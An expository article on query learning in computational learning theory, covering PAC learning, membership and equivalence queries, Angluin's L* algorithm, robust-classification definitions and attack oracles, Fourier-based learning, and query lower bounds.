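# Limits of learning by queries, and what they mean for robust classifiers

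## What does a query learner do, and what counts as a robust classifier?

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which rules an algorithm can learn from data, and how much data and computation this takes. In its basic model, a passive learner generalises from randomly drawn labelled examples. A query learner can also request the label of an input it has constructed, or propose a rule and receive an example that the rule gets wrong. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defined several kinds of query, including these two, which matter most here.

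Robust classification grew out of a practical problem, which is that small changes to an input can make a classifier mislabel it. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues altered an image of a school bus too slightly for the eye to notice, and a neural network that had recognised the original labelled the altered image an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In the thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) traces the problem back to work on spam filters from 2004. To resist these attacks, a classifier has to be right on inputs that were not in its training data, and a query learner can ask about such inputs.

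### Learning from random examples

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. Inputs come from a set X, such as all strings of n bits, and are drawn from an unknown probability distribution D. An unknown function c, the target concept, labels every input 0 or 1. The learner is given the concept class C, a family of functions that contains c. Its only other source of information is the example oracle, which takes no input. Each call to the oracle draws a fresh x from D and returns x together with c(x).

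The learner ends by producing a hypothesis h. Its error is the chance of a wrong label on a fresh input from the same distribution:

err(h) = Pr_{x∼D} [ h(x) ≠ c(x) ]

An algorithm PAC learns C if, for every target in C and every choice of ε and δ, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis with error at most ε. Here ε sets the accuracy and δ the confidence. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains why the definition needs both. To find a perfectly correct hypothesis, the learner might have to see almost every input to rule out rare exceptions, so the definition must allow some error. A random sample can also be very unrepresentative, so even approximate correctness can never be certain.

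Take the class of conjunctions, rules such as "x₁ and not x₃". The learner starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals (each variable and its negation) and, for each positive example, deletes the literals that the example makes false. With n = 4, the positive example 1100 removes not-x₁, not-x₂, x₃ and x₄. What remains always fits the sample. For any finite set H of hypotheses, a learner that finds one fitting the sample needs only

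m = (1/ε) · ( ln |H| + ln (1/δ) )

examples. There are 3ⁿ conjunctions, so for n = 20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the formula gives about 530 examples, out of roughly a million possible inputs.

An efficient PAC learner's running time and number of examples grow only polynomially in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target's description. Its hypothesis must also be quick to evaluate, because otherwise the learner could postpone all its computation until prediction.

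Valiant's version of the model is *distribution-free*, meaning that the guarantee must hold for every distribution D. A *distribution-specific* learner has to succeed only for a stated distribution, such as the uniform one, or a stated family of distributions. A *proper* learner must output a hypothesis from the concept class itself, while an *improper* one may output any predictor that is quick to evaluate. This freedom helps, for example, in learning an OR of three conjunctions. Servedio notes that such a formula can always be rewritten as an AND of clauses with at most three literals each, so a learner that outputs formulas of the second kind also learns the first kind, improperly.

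So far some concept in C fits the labels perfectly, which is the *realizable* setting. *Agnostic* learning drops that assumption. Labelled pairs (x, y) come from an arbitrary joint distribution, possibly with noise, and err(h) becomes the probability that h(x) ≠ y. The learner then competes with the best concept available and must achieve, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(h) ≤ min_{c∈C} err(c) + ε

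### Asking for labels and for counterexamples

In a *membership query*, the learner submits one input and gets back the target's label for it. The name comes from treating a concept as the set of inputs it labels 1. In Angluin's poker example, the target is the set of ordered pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second, so if the learner submits a pair of twos followed by a pair of jacks, the answer is no. When the target outputs real numbers, as many neural networks do, the query returns the number.

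An *equivalence query* submits an entire hypothesis, such as "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The oracle either confirms that it matches the target everywhere or returns a counterexample, an input on which the two differ. The pair of twos that loses to jacks is a counterexample because it fits the description but does not win. A queen-high hand that beats a jack-high one is also a counterexample, because it wins without fitting the description. The learner must succeed whichever counterexample the oracle returns.

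With both kinds of query, the usual aim is to identify the target exactly, on every input, regardless of how inputs are distributed. A learner with the more modest PAC goal doesn't need an oracle that can certify a whole rule. It can use Angluin's method, which tests the hypothesis on random examples. If an example contradicts the hypothesis, it serves as the counterexample, and if none does, the learner accepts the hypothesis. A hypothesis with error above 5% has less than a 0.6% chance of agreeing with 100 independent examples.

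Both queries have local versions, which keep the learner close to real data. These require a distance on inputs, which for bit strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. The ball B_λ(x) is the set of all inputs within distance λ of x. In a *local membership query*, the learner asks for the label of a point in B_λ(x), where x must be a training example. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *local equivalence query*, in which the learner submits a hypothesis h and a training example x. The oracle either confirms that h agrees with the target throughout B_λ(x) or returns a point in the ball where they disagree.

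### Two definitions of a robust classifier

Suppose an attacker may move an input x anywhere within B_ρ(x), where ρ is the perturbation budget. What must the classifier get right there? The literature has two answers, and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, set them side by side. *Exact-in-the-ball* robustness requires the hypothesis to agree with the target at every point the attacker can reach. The corresponding risk is

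R^E_ρ(h, c) = Pr_{x∼D} [ some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z) ]

*Constant-in-the-ball* robustness requires the hypothesis to give every reachable point the label of the original, unperturbed input:

R^C_ρ(h, c) = Pr_{x∼D} [ some z in B_ρ(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x) ]

The formulas differ only in whether they use c(z) or c(x), but they can give opposite results. In this example, inputs are three-bit strings, and the target is parity, which labels a string 1 if it contains an odd number of ones. The budget is one bit, and D always produces the string 000. The two hypotheses to compare are parity itself and the rule that labels every string 0.

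| Point z in the ball around 000 | Target c(z) | Parity hypothesis | Always-0 hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact-in-the-ball risk | – | 0 | 1 |
| Constant-in-the-ball risk | – | 1 | 0 |

The parity hypothesis is the target, so no perturbation can make the two disagree, and its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0. But flipping one bit changes the parity of any string, so its constant-in-the-ball risk is 1 under every distribution, not just the unusual D chosen here. The always-0 rule never changes its answer, but it is wrong on three of the four points.

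Which definition is better depends on the problem. In an example from Gourdeau's thesis, a handwritten six becomes a nine when rotated far enough, but a classifier under the constant-in-the-ball rule would have to keep calling it a six. The same rule works well for small, meaningless changes to a photograph. Gourdeau and colleagues (2022) recommend it where a wide margin separates the classes, and prefer the exact version where much of the data lies near the boundary between labels. The two definitions coincide if the target never changes its label within any ball around the data.

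The two definitions also differ in what is needed to check them. Checking constant-in-the-ball robustness at x requires only the label of x and the ability to run h, so the definition also applies to agnostic learning, where there may be no target. Checking exact-in-the-ball robustness requires the target's labels on the whole ball, which random examples do not supply. Local label queries therefore make sense for the exact version but would add nothing to the constant one. Under either version, efficient robust learning may stop being possible if ρ grows too fast with n. Gourdeau and colleagues call the limiting rate the class's robustness threshold.

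Much of the theory replaces the ball with an arbitrary perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs an attacker may turn x into. This set can include rotations of x or any other permitted changes. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case of robust learning in which U(x) contains only x, as *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) points out.

### Oracles that attack and oracles that train

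*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that have no explicit description of U and have to rely on attacks instead. Their *perfect attack oracle* takes a predictor f and a labelled example (x, y). It either confirms that f gives the label y to everything in U(x), or returns some z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y. f can be any function, and (x, y) need not come from the training set. This is constant-in-the-ball robustness, so z counts as an error even if f(z) is its true label. The exact-in-the-ball counterpart is the local equivalence query with λ = ρ.

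This oracle can help even a learner that knows U. For strings of 100 bits and a budget of five flips, each ball holds about 79 million points, and ruling out an attack by brute force means running the predictor on all of them. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect attack oracle is intractable in general. The attack programs used in training can miss adversarial examples, so a guarantee proved with the perfect oracle may not hold with these programs.

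A *robust training oracle* does more of the learner's work. It takes a labelled sample (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where n now counts examples, and returns a hypothesis from the class F that minimises

(1/n) · Σᵢ max_{z∈U(xᵢ)} 1[ f(z) ≠ yᵢ ]

The term for example i is 1 if at least one permitted perturbation makes f misclassify the example and 0 otherwise, so the oracle returns the hypothesis with the fewest robust errors on the sample. This is called robust empirical risk minimization. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats adversarial training, the common practice of training on perturbed copies of the data, as a heuristic version of this oracle. The oracle minimizes robust errors only on the sample and does not guarantee that its hypothesis is robust on fresh inputs.

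| Oracle | Goes in | Comes back | What answering takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random example | nothing | an input drawn from D, with its label | a source of labelled data |
| Membership query | any input | its label | the target at that input |
| Equivalence query | a hypothesis | "correct", or an input where it is wrong | the target everywhere |
| Local membership query | an input within λ of a training example | its label | the target near the data |
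| Local equivalence query | a hypothesis and a training example | "correct in the ball", or a point of the ball where it is wrong | the target throughout the ball |
| Perfect attack oracle | a predictor and a labelled example | "robust", or a misclassified perturbation | the perturbation set and a complete search of it |
| Robust training oracle | a labelled sample | the hypothesis in the class with the fewest robust errors | the perturbation set and a search through the class |

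The order runs only roughly from weak to strong. An equivalence query adds little for a PAC learner that can test hypotheses on random examples, but it does help with exact identification. On bit strings, a local equivalence query with λ = n is the same as an ordinary, global one, but Gourdeau's thesis shows that for smaller radii the two are incomparable in general. This is because the global oracle may return a counterexample far from any data, while the local oracle can only return counterexamples inside the ball.

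### Three costs and three dimensions

A learner uses examples, queries and computing time. Reading an example or posing a query takes at least one step, so computing time limits how many of each the learner can use. But a learner that needs few examples and queries may still need an enormous amount of computation. A call to an oracle counts as one query however long a real program would take to answer it, so Montasser counts calls to the robust training oracle separately from training examples.

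Learning theory estimates the first two quantities with measures of how rich a class is. A simple example is the class of thresholds on a line, which contains, for each real number a, the function that labels x with 1 if x ≥ a and 0 otherwise.

The *VC dimension* d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but given two points, they cannot label the left one 1 and the right one 0, so d = 1. The number of random examples that PAC learning takes grows in proportion to d, so thresholds are easy to learn even though there are infinitely many of them.

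The *dual VC dimension* d* exchanges the roles of points and hypotheses. It is the size of the largest set of hypotheses on which suitable points produce every pattern of labels. For two thresholds a₁ < a₂, a point to the left of both gets the labels (0, 0), a point between them gets (1, 0), and a point to the right of both gets (1, 1). No point gets (0, 1), so d* = 1 as well. The two dimensions are also equal for halfspaces, which have flat boundaries. In general d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach that bound, so d* can be exponentially larger than d. The dual dimension matters for learners that combine many hypotheses by a vote.

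*Littlestone dimension* comes from online learning, where the learner predicts the label of one input at a time and then sees the true label. An adversary picks the inputs and labels, but some function in the class must fit everything revealed so far. The dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force the best learner to make. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree with an input at each node and a label on each branch, where each path from top to bottom fits some function in the class.

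The Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite. The adversary first presents ½. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary answers that the true label is 0, so the threshold lies to the right and the next input is ¾. If the learner predicts 0, the true label is 1 and the next input is ¼. Each round forces a mistake and halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, and this can continue forever. With only 1,024 possible thresholds, the adversary could force only ten mistakes this way. The Littlestone dimension is always at least the VC dimension, and for a finite class it is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions.

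An online learner that makes at most M mistakes can be used as a query learner that sees at most M counterexamples. It submits its current hypothesis, treats the counterexample as a mistake, and updates. Since the learner doesn't choose the counterexample, the worst case resembles online learning against an adversary. Thresholds can be easy to learn from random examples but impossible to identify from counterexamples alone, because random examples aren't chosen to hinder the learner.

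### Two ways for a learner to fail

Some failures are *information-theoretic*: the answers do not determine the target closely enough, so more computing power does not help. For example, suppose the target on three-bit strings is either "the first bit" or "the second bit", and let D be uniform on 000, 001, 110 and 111, where those two bits always match. Every random example then has the same label under both targets. Either guess has zero ordinary error, but the learner cannot guarantee exact-in-the-ball robustness with a budget of one bit. From each of the four strings, an attacker can flip one of the first two bits and reach a string on which the candidates disagree, where any hypothesis must be wrong for one of them. Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) use the general version of this example. More random examples do not help, but a single membership query for the label of 100 identifies the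 target.

Other failures are *computational*: the answers determine the target well enough, but no efficient algorithm can work it out from them. Suppose a 128-bit key fixes the target, so that the class has 2¹²⁸ members. With ε and δ both at 1%, the sample-size formula gives about 9,300 random examples as enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that any hypothesis in the class that fits them has error at most 1%. Finding such a hypothesis by trying keys in turn could take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. Servedio makes the same point about a far richer class, all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, for which a polynomial number of examples would be enough if computing time were unlimited. Some keyed functions have a shortcut, but pseudorandom functions do not. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes these as keyed functions that look random to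 any efficient observer. They have no shortcut even for a learner that chooses its own inputs.

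## What can queries learn that random examples cannot?

A learner can't learn pseudorandom functions even when it chooses its own inputs, but many other classes become easy to learn when it can. The best-known case is the finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one letter at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. The machine accepts the string, giving it label 1, if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, an automaton that accepts strings of a's and b's with an odd number of b's needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". The learner sees a string's label but not the states the machine passes through.

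### Learning an automaton with L*

Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, infers the states by adding the same endings to different strings. If the target accepts one string with a given ending but rejects another with the same ending, the two strings must lead to different states.

L* keeps this evidence in an observation table. The rows are a set of *access strings*, plus each access string extended by one letter. The columns are endings. Each entry is the label of the row's string followed by the column's ending, which L* obtains with a membership query. At first the only access string and the only ending are the empty string, ε. L* then repairs the table until it has two properties, as the lecture slides *Learning with queries* set out:

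- The table is *closed* if every extended string has the same row as some access string. If one does not, it leads to a new state, and L* makes it an access string.
- The table is *consistent* if any two access strings with equal rows still have equal rows after the same letter is added to both. If adding the letter a makes their rows differ in the column for ending z, L* adds az as a new column, which tells the two strings apart.

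L* then builds an automaton with one state for each distinct row among the access strings. From the state for string u, the letter a leads to the state with the same row as ua. A state accepts if its entry in the ε column is 1. L* submits this automaton as an equivalence query. If it receives a counterexample, it adds that string and all its prefixes to the access strings and repairs the table again.

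For the two-state target above, the first table has label 0 for ε and a, and 1 for b. No access string has the same row as b, so L* makes b an access string and queries ba (label 1) and bb (label 0). The table is now closed and consistent. In the resulting automaton, a leaves the state unchanged and b switches it, as in the target. The run took five membership queries and one equivalence query. Every two-state automaton is this easy if neither state is redundant, because one state accepts and the other rejects, so the ε column already separates them.

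With three states, L* may need a counterexample. Suppose the target accepts a string if its number of b's leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The first table contains only zeros, so L* proposes an automaton that rejects everything. If the counterexample is bb, L* adds b and bb to the access strings. Now ε and b have equal rows, but adding the letter b to each gives b, with label 0, and bb, with label 1. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds b as an ending:

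| String | Role | Label with ending ε | Label with ending b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | access string | 0 | 0 |
| b | access string | 0 | 1 |
| bb | access string | 1 | 0 |
| a | extension | 0 | 0 |
| ba | extension | 0 | 1 |
| bba | extension | 1 | 0 |
| bbb | extension | 0 | 0 |

The access strings now have three different rows. The row for bbb matches the row for ε, so the third b leads back to the start state, and the resulting automaton is the target.

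The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* analyse a variant that gets more out of each counterexample. It replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the access string for the state that the proposed automaton has reached. With nothing replaced, the string has the counterexample's own label, and with everything replaced it has the opposite one. A binary search finds a letter at which the label changes, and this reveals a new state together with an ending that distinguishes it. For a target with m states over an alphabet of A letters, and counterexamples of length at most n, the variant needs at most

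m equivalence queries and m²(1 + A) + m log₂ n membership queries.

An automaton with 100 states and a two-letter alphabet can be identified exactly with 100 equivalence queries and about 31,000 membership queries, if counterexamples have at most 1,000 letters. Identifying automata exactly and efficiently requires both kinds of query, but a PAC learner can use random examples instead of equivalence queries.

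### Automata from random examples alone

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient distribution-free algorithm for learning finite automata from random examples, without membership queries, could break the RSA cryptosystem. This holds even if the algorithm's hypothesis doesn't have to be an automaton and its predictions are only slightly better than guessing.

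In a public-key system such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt messages and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption function. If she could learn that function from these examples, she could read other people's messages.

Servedio describes a version in which N is the product of two secret primes and the encryption of x is x³ mod N. In a toy case with N = 5 × 11 = 55, the messages 2, 3 and 4 become 8, 27 and 9. Decrypting y means computing y²⁷ mod 55. The exponent 27 is easy to find only for someone who knows the factors of N.

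This function looks too complicated for a small automaton, so Kearns and Valiant moved part of the computation into the input. The input includes the successive squares y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and y¹⁶ mod N, which anyone can compute from y. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, decryption then only requires multiplying four of these five numbers, and the secret is which four. A small Boolean formula can compute each bit of the result, and known reductions extend the hardness from formulas to automata.

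L* does not break RSA, because its membership queries would require decryptions of ciphertexts that the learner chose, and this eavesdropper cannot get them. The hardness result depends on the unproved assumption that RSA and related problems in number theory have no efficient solution.

### Parities with noisy labels

A parity function has a secret set S of bit positions and labels an input 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. When the labels are correct, random examples are enough to find S, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination can solve the equations.

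Elimination fails when labels are noisy, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the sum of 20 labels is correct only 50.6% of the time. The fastest known algorithm for parities with random noise takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

A learner with membership queries can test one position at a time. It checks whether S contains position i by querying a random input with and without bit i flipped. The two true labels differ exactly when i is in S. At 10% noise, comparing the observed labels gives the right answer 82% of the time, so a majority vote over a few dozen random pairs reliably shows whether i is in S.

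This works because the errors are random. If an adversary can choose which inputs have wrong labels, and can corrupt nearly half of them, the pairs can give wrong answers. The Goldreich–Levin theorem, a result from cryptography, covers this harder case. Define the correlation between a function and a parity as the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Trevisan and Etesami (2005) state the theorem in *Notes for Lecture 9*: an algorithm with query access to any function f can, with high probability, list every parity whose correlation with f is at least τ in absolute value, in time polynomial in n and 1/τ. It returns a list because several parities may qualify, but at most 1/τ² can. For parities that agree with f on at least 60% of inputs, τ is 0.2, so there are at most 25.

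### From parities to decision trees

In the early 1990s Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour used this theorem to learn functions that are not close to any single parity. Write both bits and labels as +1 and −1, so that the parity on S becomes the product χ_S(x) of the bits in S. Every function f is then a weighted sum of parities:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · χ_S(x), where f̂(S) = E_x [ f(x) · χ_S(x) ]

The expectation is over uniformly random inputs, and the weight f̂(S), called a *Fourier coefficient*, is the correlation defined above. For example, the smaller of two bits is

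min(x₁, x₂) = −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1 when f takes only the values +1 and −1.

There are 2ⁿ coefficients, too many to check individually, so the algorithm searches them in groups. It first separates the coefficients whose sets contain position 1 from the rest and estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each group. It discards any group whose sum is below a threshold β and splits the remaining groups by position 2, then position 3, and so on. Since all the squares add up to 1, at most 1/β groups can reach the threshold at any stage.

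To estimate the sum for a group, the algorithm needs a particular kind of input pair. Suppose the group contains every set whose members among the first r positions are exactly T. The learner draws two random beginnings x and y of r bits each and one random ending z that both will share. It then averages the following product over many draws:

f(xz) · f(yz) · χ_T(x) · χ_T(y)

Random examples almost never include such pairs. With 100 bits and r = 20, two uniformly random examples share their last 80 bits with probability 2⁻⁸⁰.

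A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and outputs the label of the leaf it reaches. If it has m leaves, the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most m, because each leaf contributes at most 1. The learner finds and estimates every coefficient of size at least τ = ε/(2m), then predicts the sign of the resulting sum. Each coefficient it leaves out is smaller than τ, so their squares add up to at most τm = ε/2, as Trevisan and Etesami calculate. Precise enough estimates keep the remaining error below ε/2. For a tree with 10 leaves and a permitted error of 10%, τ is 0.005 and at most 2,000 coefficients can be that large, however many input bits there are.

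The guarantee holds only for the uniform distribution, but the method extends beyond trees. In *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, Blum, Furst and colleagues (1993) proved that the method predicts better than chance on DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs. Jeffrey Jackson later combined it with boosting, which turns weak predictors into accurate ones, to get a polynomial-time learner for DNF. The algorithm that Servedio describes for learning polynomial-size DNF from uniform random examples alone takes time n^(O(log(n/ε))), which is more than polynomial.

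### Functions of k relevant bits

A label often depends on only a small part of the input. A *k-junta* is a function of n bits that depends on at most k of them. In Servedio's example, n = 1,000 and k = 3. The label is x₈₈₈ when x₁ is 0, and the opposite of x₃₇₅ when x₁ is 1.

A query learner can find the relevant bits by binary search. The all-zeros input has label 0, and the input with ones in positions 501 to 1,000 has label 1. The learner next queries an input with ones only in positions 501 to 750. Its label is 0, so adding the ones in positions 751 to 1,000 changes the label, which means at least one of those positions is relevant. The learner needs at most nine such queries to find position 888. It then tries each setting of the known relevant bits while varying the rest at random, and starts another search whenever the label changes. Once it has found all k relevant positions, it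 queries all 2^k settings of those bits. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, give the time for learning juntas with queries under the uniform distribution as poly(n) · 2^(O(k)).

The comparison with random examples uses a restricted kind of learner, which sees only averages. In a *statistical query*, the learner submits a test φ that takes an input and a label and returns 0 or 1, along with a tolerance τ. The oracle returns a number within τ of

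Pr_{x∼D} [ φ(x, c(x)) = 1 ]

A statistical query asks for an average over random examples, such as how often the label equals the third bit. Random examples are enough to estimate the answer, and despite the name, the learner does not get to choose an input and see its label. Michael Kearns introduced the model because any efficient algorithm that uses only such averages can be adapted to tolerate random label noise at any rate below one half. Most known algorithms for learning from random examples fit the model, but Gaussian elimination does not.

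Parities show why averages can be uninformative. Under the uniform distribution, any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so testing the wrong set of bits gives no hint about the right one. For any query with tolerance τ, at most 1/τ² parities can move the answer by more than τ from the value that random labels would give. The oracle can return that value for all the others, so each query eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ parities of k bits, and a query with tolerance 0.001 eliminates at most a million of them. Parities of k bits are k-juntas, and learning k-juntas with statistical queries takes time n^(Ω(k)), where the exponent grows at least in proportion to k.

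This lower bound needs no cryptographic assumption but applies only to statistical-query algorithms. With correct labels and uniform inputs, Gregory Valiant's algorithm learns juntas from random examples in roughly n^(0.6k) time, still far slower than with membership queries. Lange and Qiao note that, with noisy labels, no algorithm using random examples can be expected to beat n^(Ω(k)) time if parities of few bits are as hard to learn under noise as researchers believe. They report a similar gap for polynomial-size decision trees, which can be learned in polynomial time with membership queries but take statistical-query algorithms n^(Ω(log n)) time.

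### Changing one part of an input

Angluin's algorithm for monotone DNF (ORs of conjunctions without negations) shows most clearly what these query learners have in common. Suppose the target is "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄ and x₅)" and the learner receives the positive counterexample 11101. It switches off each 1 in turn and queries the result. Switching off x₁ or x₂ changes the label to 0, so the learner switches those bits back on. Switching off x₃ and x₅ leaves the label at 1, so they stay off. The remaining 1s give the conjunction "x₁ and x₂". For a target with m conjunctions over n variables, the algorithm needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. From random examples alone, monotone DNF is essentially as hard to learn as DNF with negations.

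The other algorithms make the same kind of controlled comparison. L* and the search for Fourier coefficients both try different beginnings with the same ending. Lange and Qiao observe that many query learners for specific distributions use their queries only to compare inputs with altered copies, or to take averages over inputs with some bits held fixed. By contrast, two random 100-bit inputs differ in about 50 places, so a difference in their labels doesn't reveal which of those places is responsible.

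## How many queries can be necessary with unlimited computing power?

Changing one part of an input is informative only if the label sometimes changes. When the target assigns the label 0 to almost every input, nearly all queries get the same answer, and more computation can't supply the missing information.

### One positive input among 2ⁿ

The simplest such class consists of the singletons, concepts that label exactly one n-bit string 1 and every other string 0. Angluin proved that identifying a singleton can take 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries. In the proof, an adversary answers 0 to every query without choosing a target in advance. Each answer rules out at most one string, and any string the learner has not tried could still be the target. With n = 3 there are eight candidates, and six queries leave at least two of them, so the learner needs a seventh. With n = 30 it needs more than a billion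 queries.

Equivalence queries are no better if the learner may propose only singletons. The adversary rejects each proposal and returns the proposed string itself as the counterexample, which again removes only one candidate. If the learner may also propose the rule that labels everything 0, which is not a singleton, one query is enough, because the only possible counterexample is the string the learner is looking for. The lower bound therefore depends on which hypotheses the learner may propose.

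Requiring exact learning also adds to the number of queries. For n = 30 and ε = δ = 1%, the sample-size formula for PAC learning gives only about 2,540 random examples. If the positive string is too rare to appear among them, a learner that misclassifies it still makes almost no errors.

### Conjunctions with and without negations

A monotone conjunction, which has no negated variables, always labels the all-ones input 1. A learner can identify any such conjunction on n variables with n queries, each switching off a different bit of that input. Suppose n = 4 and the target is "x₁ and x₃". The queries 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 get the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, so x₁ and x₃ are in the conjunction and x₂ and x₄ are not.

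With negations allowed, the learner no longer has a known input to start from. The conjunction "x₁ and not-x₂ and x₃ and not-x₄" is true only for 1010. There are 16 conjunctions that mention all four variables, each true for a different input, so the adversary from the singleton argument can force 15 queries. For 20 variables, monotone conjunctions take 20 membership queries, while general ones can take 1,048,575.

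The only difficulty here is finding one positive input. A learner that already has 1010 can flip each bit in turn and identify the conjunction with four more membership queries. An equivalence query can supply the positive input. The PAC learner for conjunctions, which deletes literals that a positive example makes false, works with equivalence queries alone. Its hypotheses are never true where the target is false, so every counterexample is positive, and the learner identifies the target after at most n + 1 counterexamples.

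Angluin explains this success as a *majority vote*. Suppose a class has N concepts and the learner may propose any function. It proposes the one that labels each input as most of the remaining candidates do. Every counterexample then rules out at least half of the candidates, so log₂ N equivalence queries are enough. For conjunctions, the surviving literals joined by "and" compute this vote. If an input makes a surviving literal false, at least half of the remaining candidates contain that literal and label the input 0. For singletons, the majority vote labels every input 0, and that function is outside the class.

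### Approximate fingerprints

A learner that may propose any hypothesis can use majority vote, so it never needs many equivalence queries for a class of moderate size. Lower bounds on these queries must therefore come from restricting the hypotheses. Angluin proved such a bound for finite automata in 1990. If the learner may propose only automata of polynomial size, it cannot identify the target with polynomially many equivalence queries, however long it computes between them.

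The proof uses *approximate fingerprints*, which Gavaldà (1994), in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries*, defines in a slightly modified form. Let T be a finite set of possible targets. An input w and a label b form an α-approximate fingerprint for T if

|{ c ∈ T : c(w) = b }| < α · |T|

In words, few targets in T give w the label b. If the learner proposes a hypothesis h with h(w) = b, the adversary returns w as a counterexample. This eliminates only the targets that agree with h at w, which are less than a fraction α of T. Suppose that for every polynomial q, the class contains a set T of small concepts for which every hypothesis of size up to q(n) has such a w, with α = 1/q(n). The learner then needs at least q(n)/2 queries. Since this holds for every polynomial q, no polynomial number of queries is enough.

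Automata have this property because they are bad at comparing long strings. Consider inputs made of n blocks, each with two halves of n bits. Each target in T has one fixed position for each block, and accepts the input if the two halves of every block have the same bit at that block's position. With n = 4 and position 2, the block 0110 1101 passes because both halves have a 1 there. An automaton can check this by storing only one bit at a time, so 3n² + 2 states are enough.

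Every target in T accepts an input if the two halves of each block are identical. If the learner's hypothesis rejects such an input, the adversary returns it and eliminates no target. If the hypothesis accepts all such inputs, the adversary looks for an input that it accepts but almost all targets reject. For n = 100, there are more than ten million 100-bit strings that each differ from all the others in at least 25 positions. An automaton with at most ten million states must reach the same state after reading two of these strings, u and v, so it cannot distinguish the block uv from the block vv. The adversary finds such a pair for every block and builds an input that the hypothesis accepts, although the halves of each block differ in at least a quarter of their positions. A target accepts this input only if, in every one of the 100 blocks, it picked a position where the halves agree. At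 most (3/4)¹⁰⁰ of the targets did, or about 3 in ten trillion.

The learner may therefore need about three trillion equivalence queries to find a target with 30,002 states, even if its hypotheses can have ten million states. Majority vote would need at most 664 queries, because T contains 100¹⁰⁰ targets. But the vote has to compare whole halves of blocks, which an automaton of reasonable size cannot do.

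Membership queries alone also fail, because an automaton with n + 2 states can accept a single n-bit string and nothing else, and the singleton argument gives a lower bound of 2ⁿ − 1 queries for finding it. L* avoids both problems by combining the two kinds of query.

Gavaldà proved the converse of Angluin's theorem, which is that every class without approximate fingerprints can be learned with only polynomially many equivalence queries. In such a class, there is always a polynomial-size hypothesis for which any counterexample eliminates at least a fraction 1/q(n) of the remaining candidates. This is a weak form of majority vote. If there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidates, about 0.7 · (n + 1) · q(n) counterexamples are enough to leave only one. With n = 100 and q(n) = 1,000, that is about 70,000.

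Finding the right hypothesis may take a lot of computation, but Gavaldà also limits how much for classes in which it is easy to recognise a valid description and to evaluate it on an input. For these classes, the search would take polynomial time if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Proving such a class unlearnable from equivalence queries without finding approximate fingerprints would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture.

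### Labels only for inputs that occur naturally

In many applications the learner can request labels only for inputs in a large unlabelled pool drawn from D, such as a collection of web pages, and cannot make up its own. This is called *active learning*, and it is measured by the number of labels requested. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) showed how much that number varies even between very simple classes.

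An active learner can find a threshold on a line by binary search. Once it sorts a pool of 10,000 unlabeled points, their hidden labels form a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. It can find the switch by querying 14 labels, and the resulting threshold almost certainly has error below 0.1%. In general, learning a threshold to error ε takes about log(1/ε) labels, while a learner that queries random points needs about 1/ε.

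An interval labels the points between two endpoints 1 and all others 0. If the line is divided into 1/ε pieces of probability ε each, and the target is 1 on just one of them, a label of 0 rules out only the piece that contains the queried point. The learner then faces the singleton problem again, with 1/ε candidates in place of 2ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, it has to try about 500 of the 1,000 pieces to have an even chance of finding the right one. Halfspaces in the plane have the same problem when the data lie on a circle, because a straight line can cut off any one small arc.

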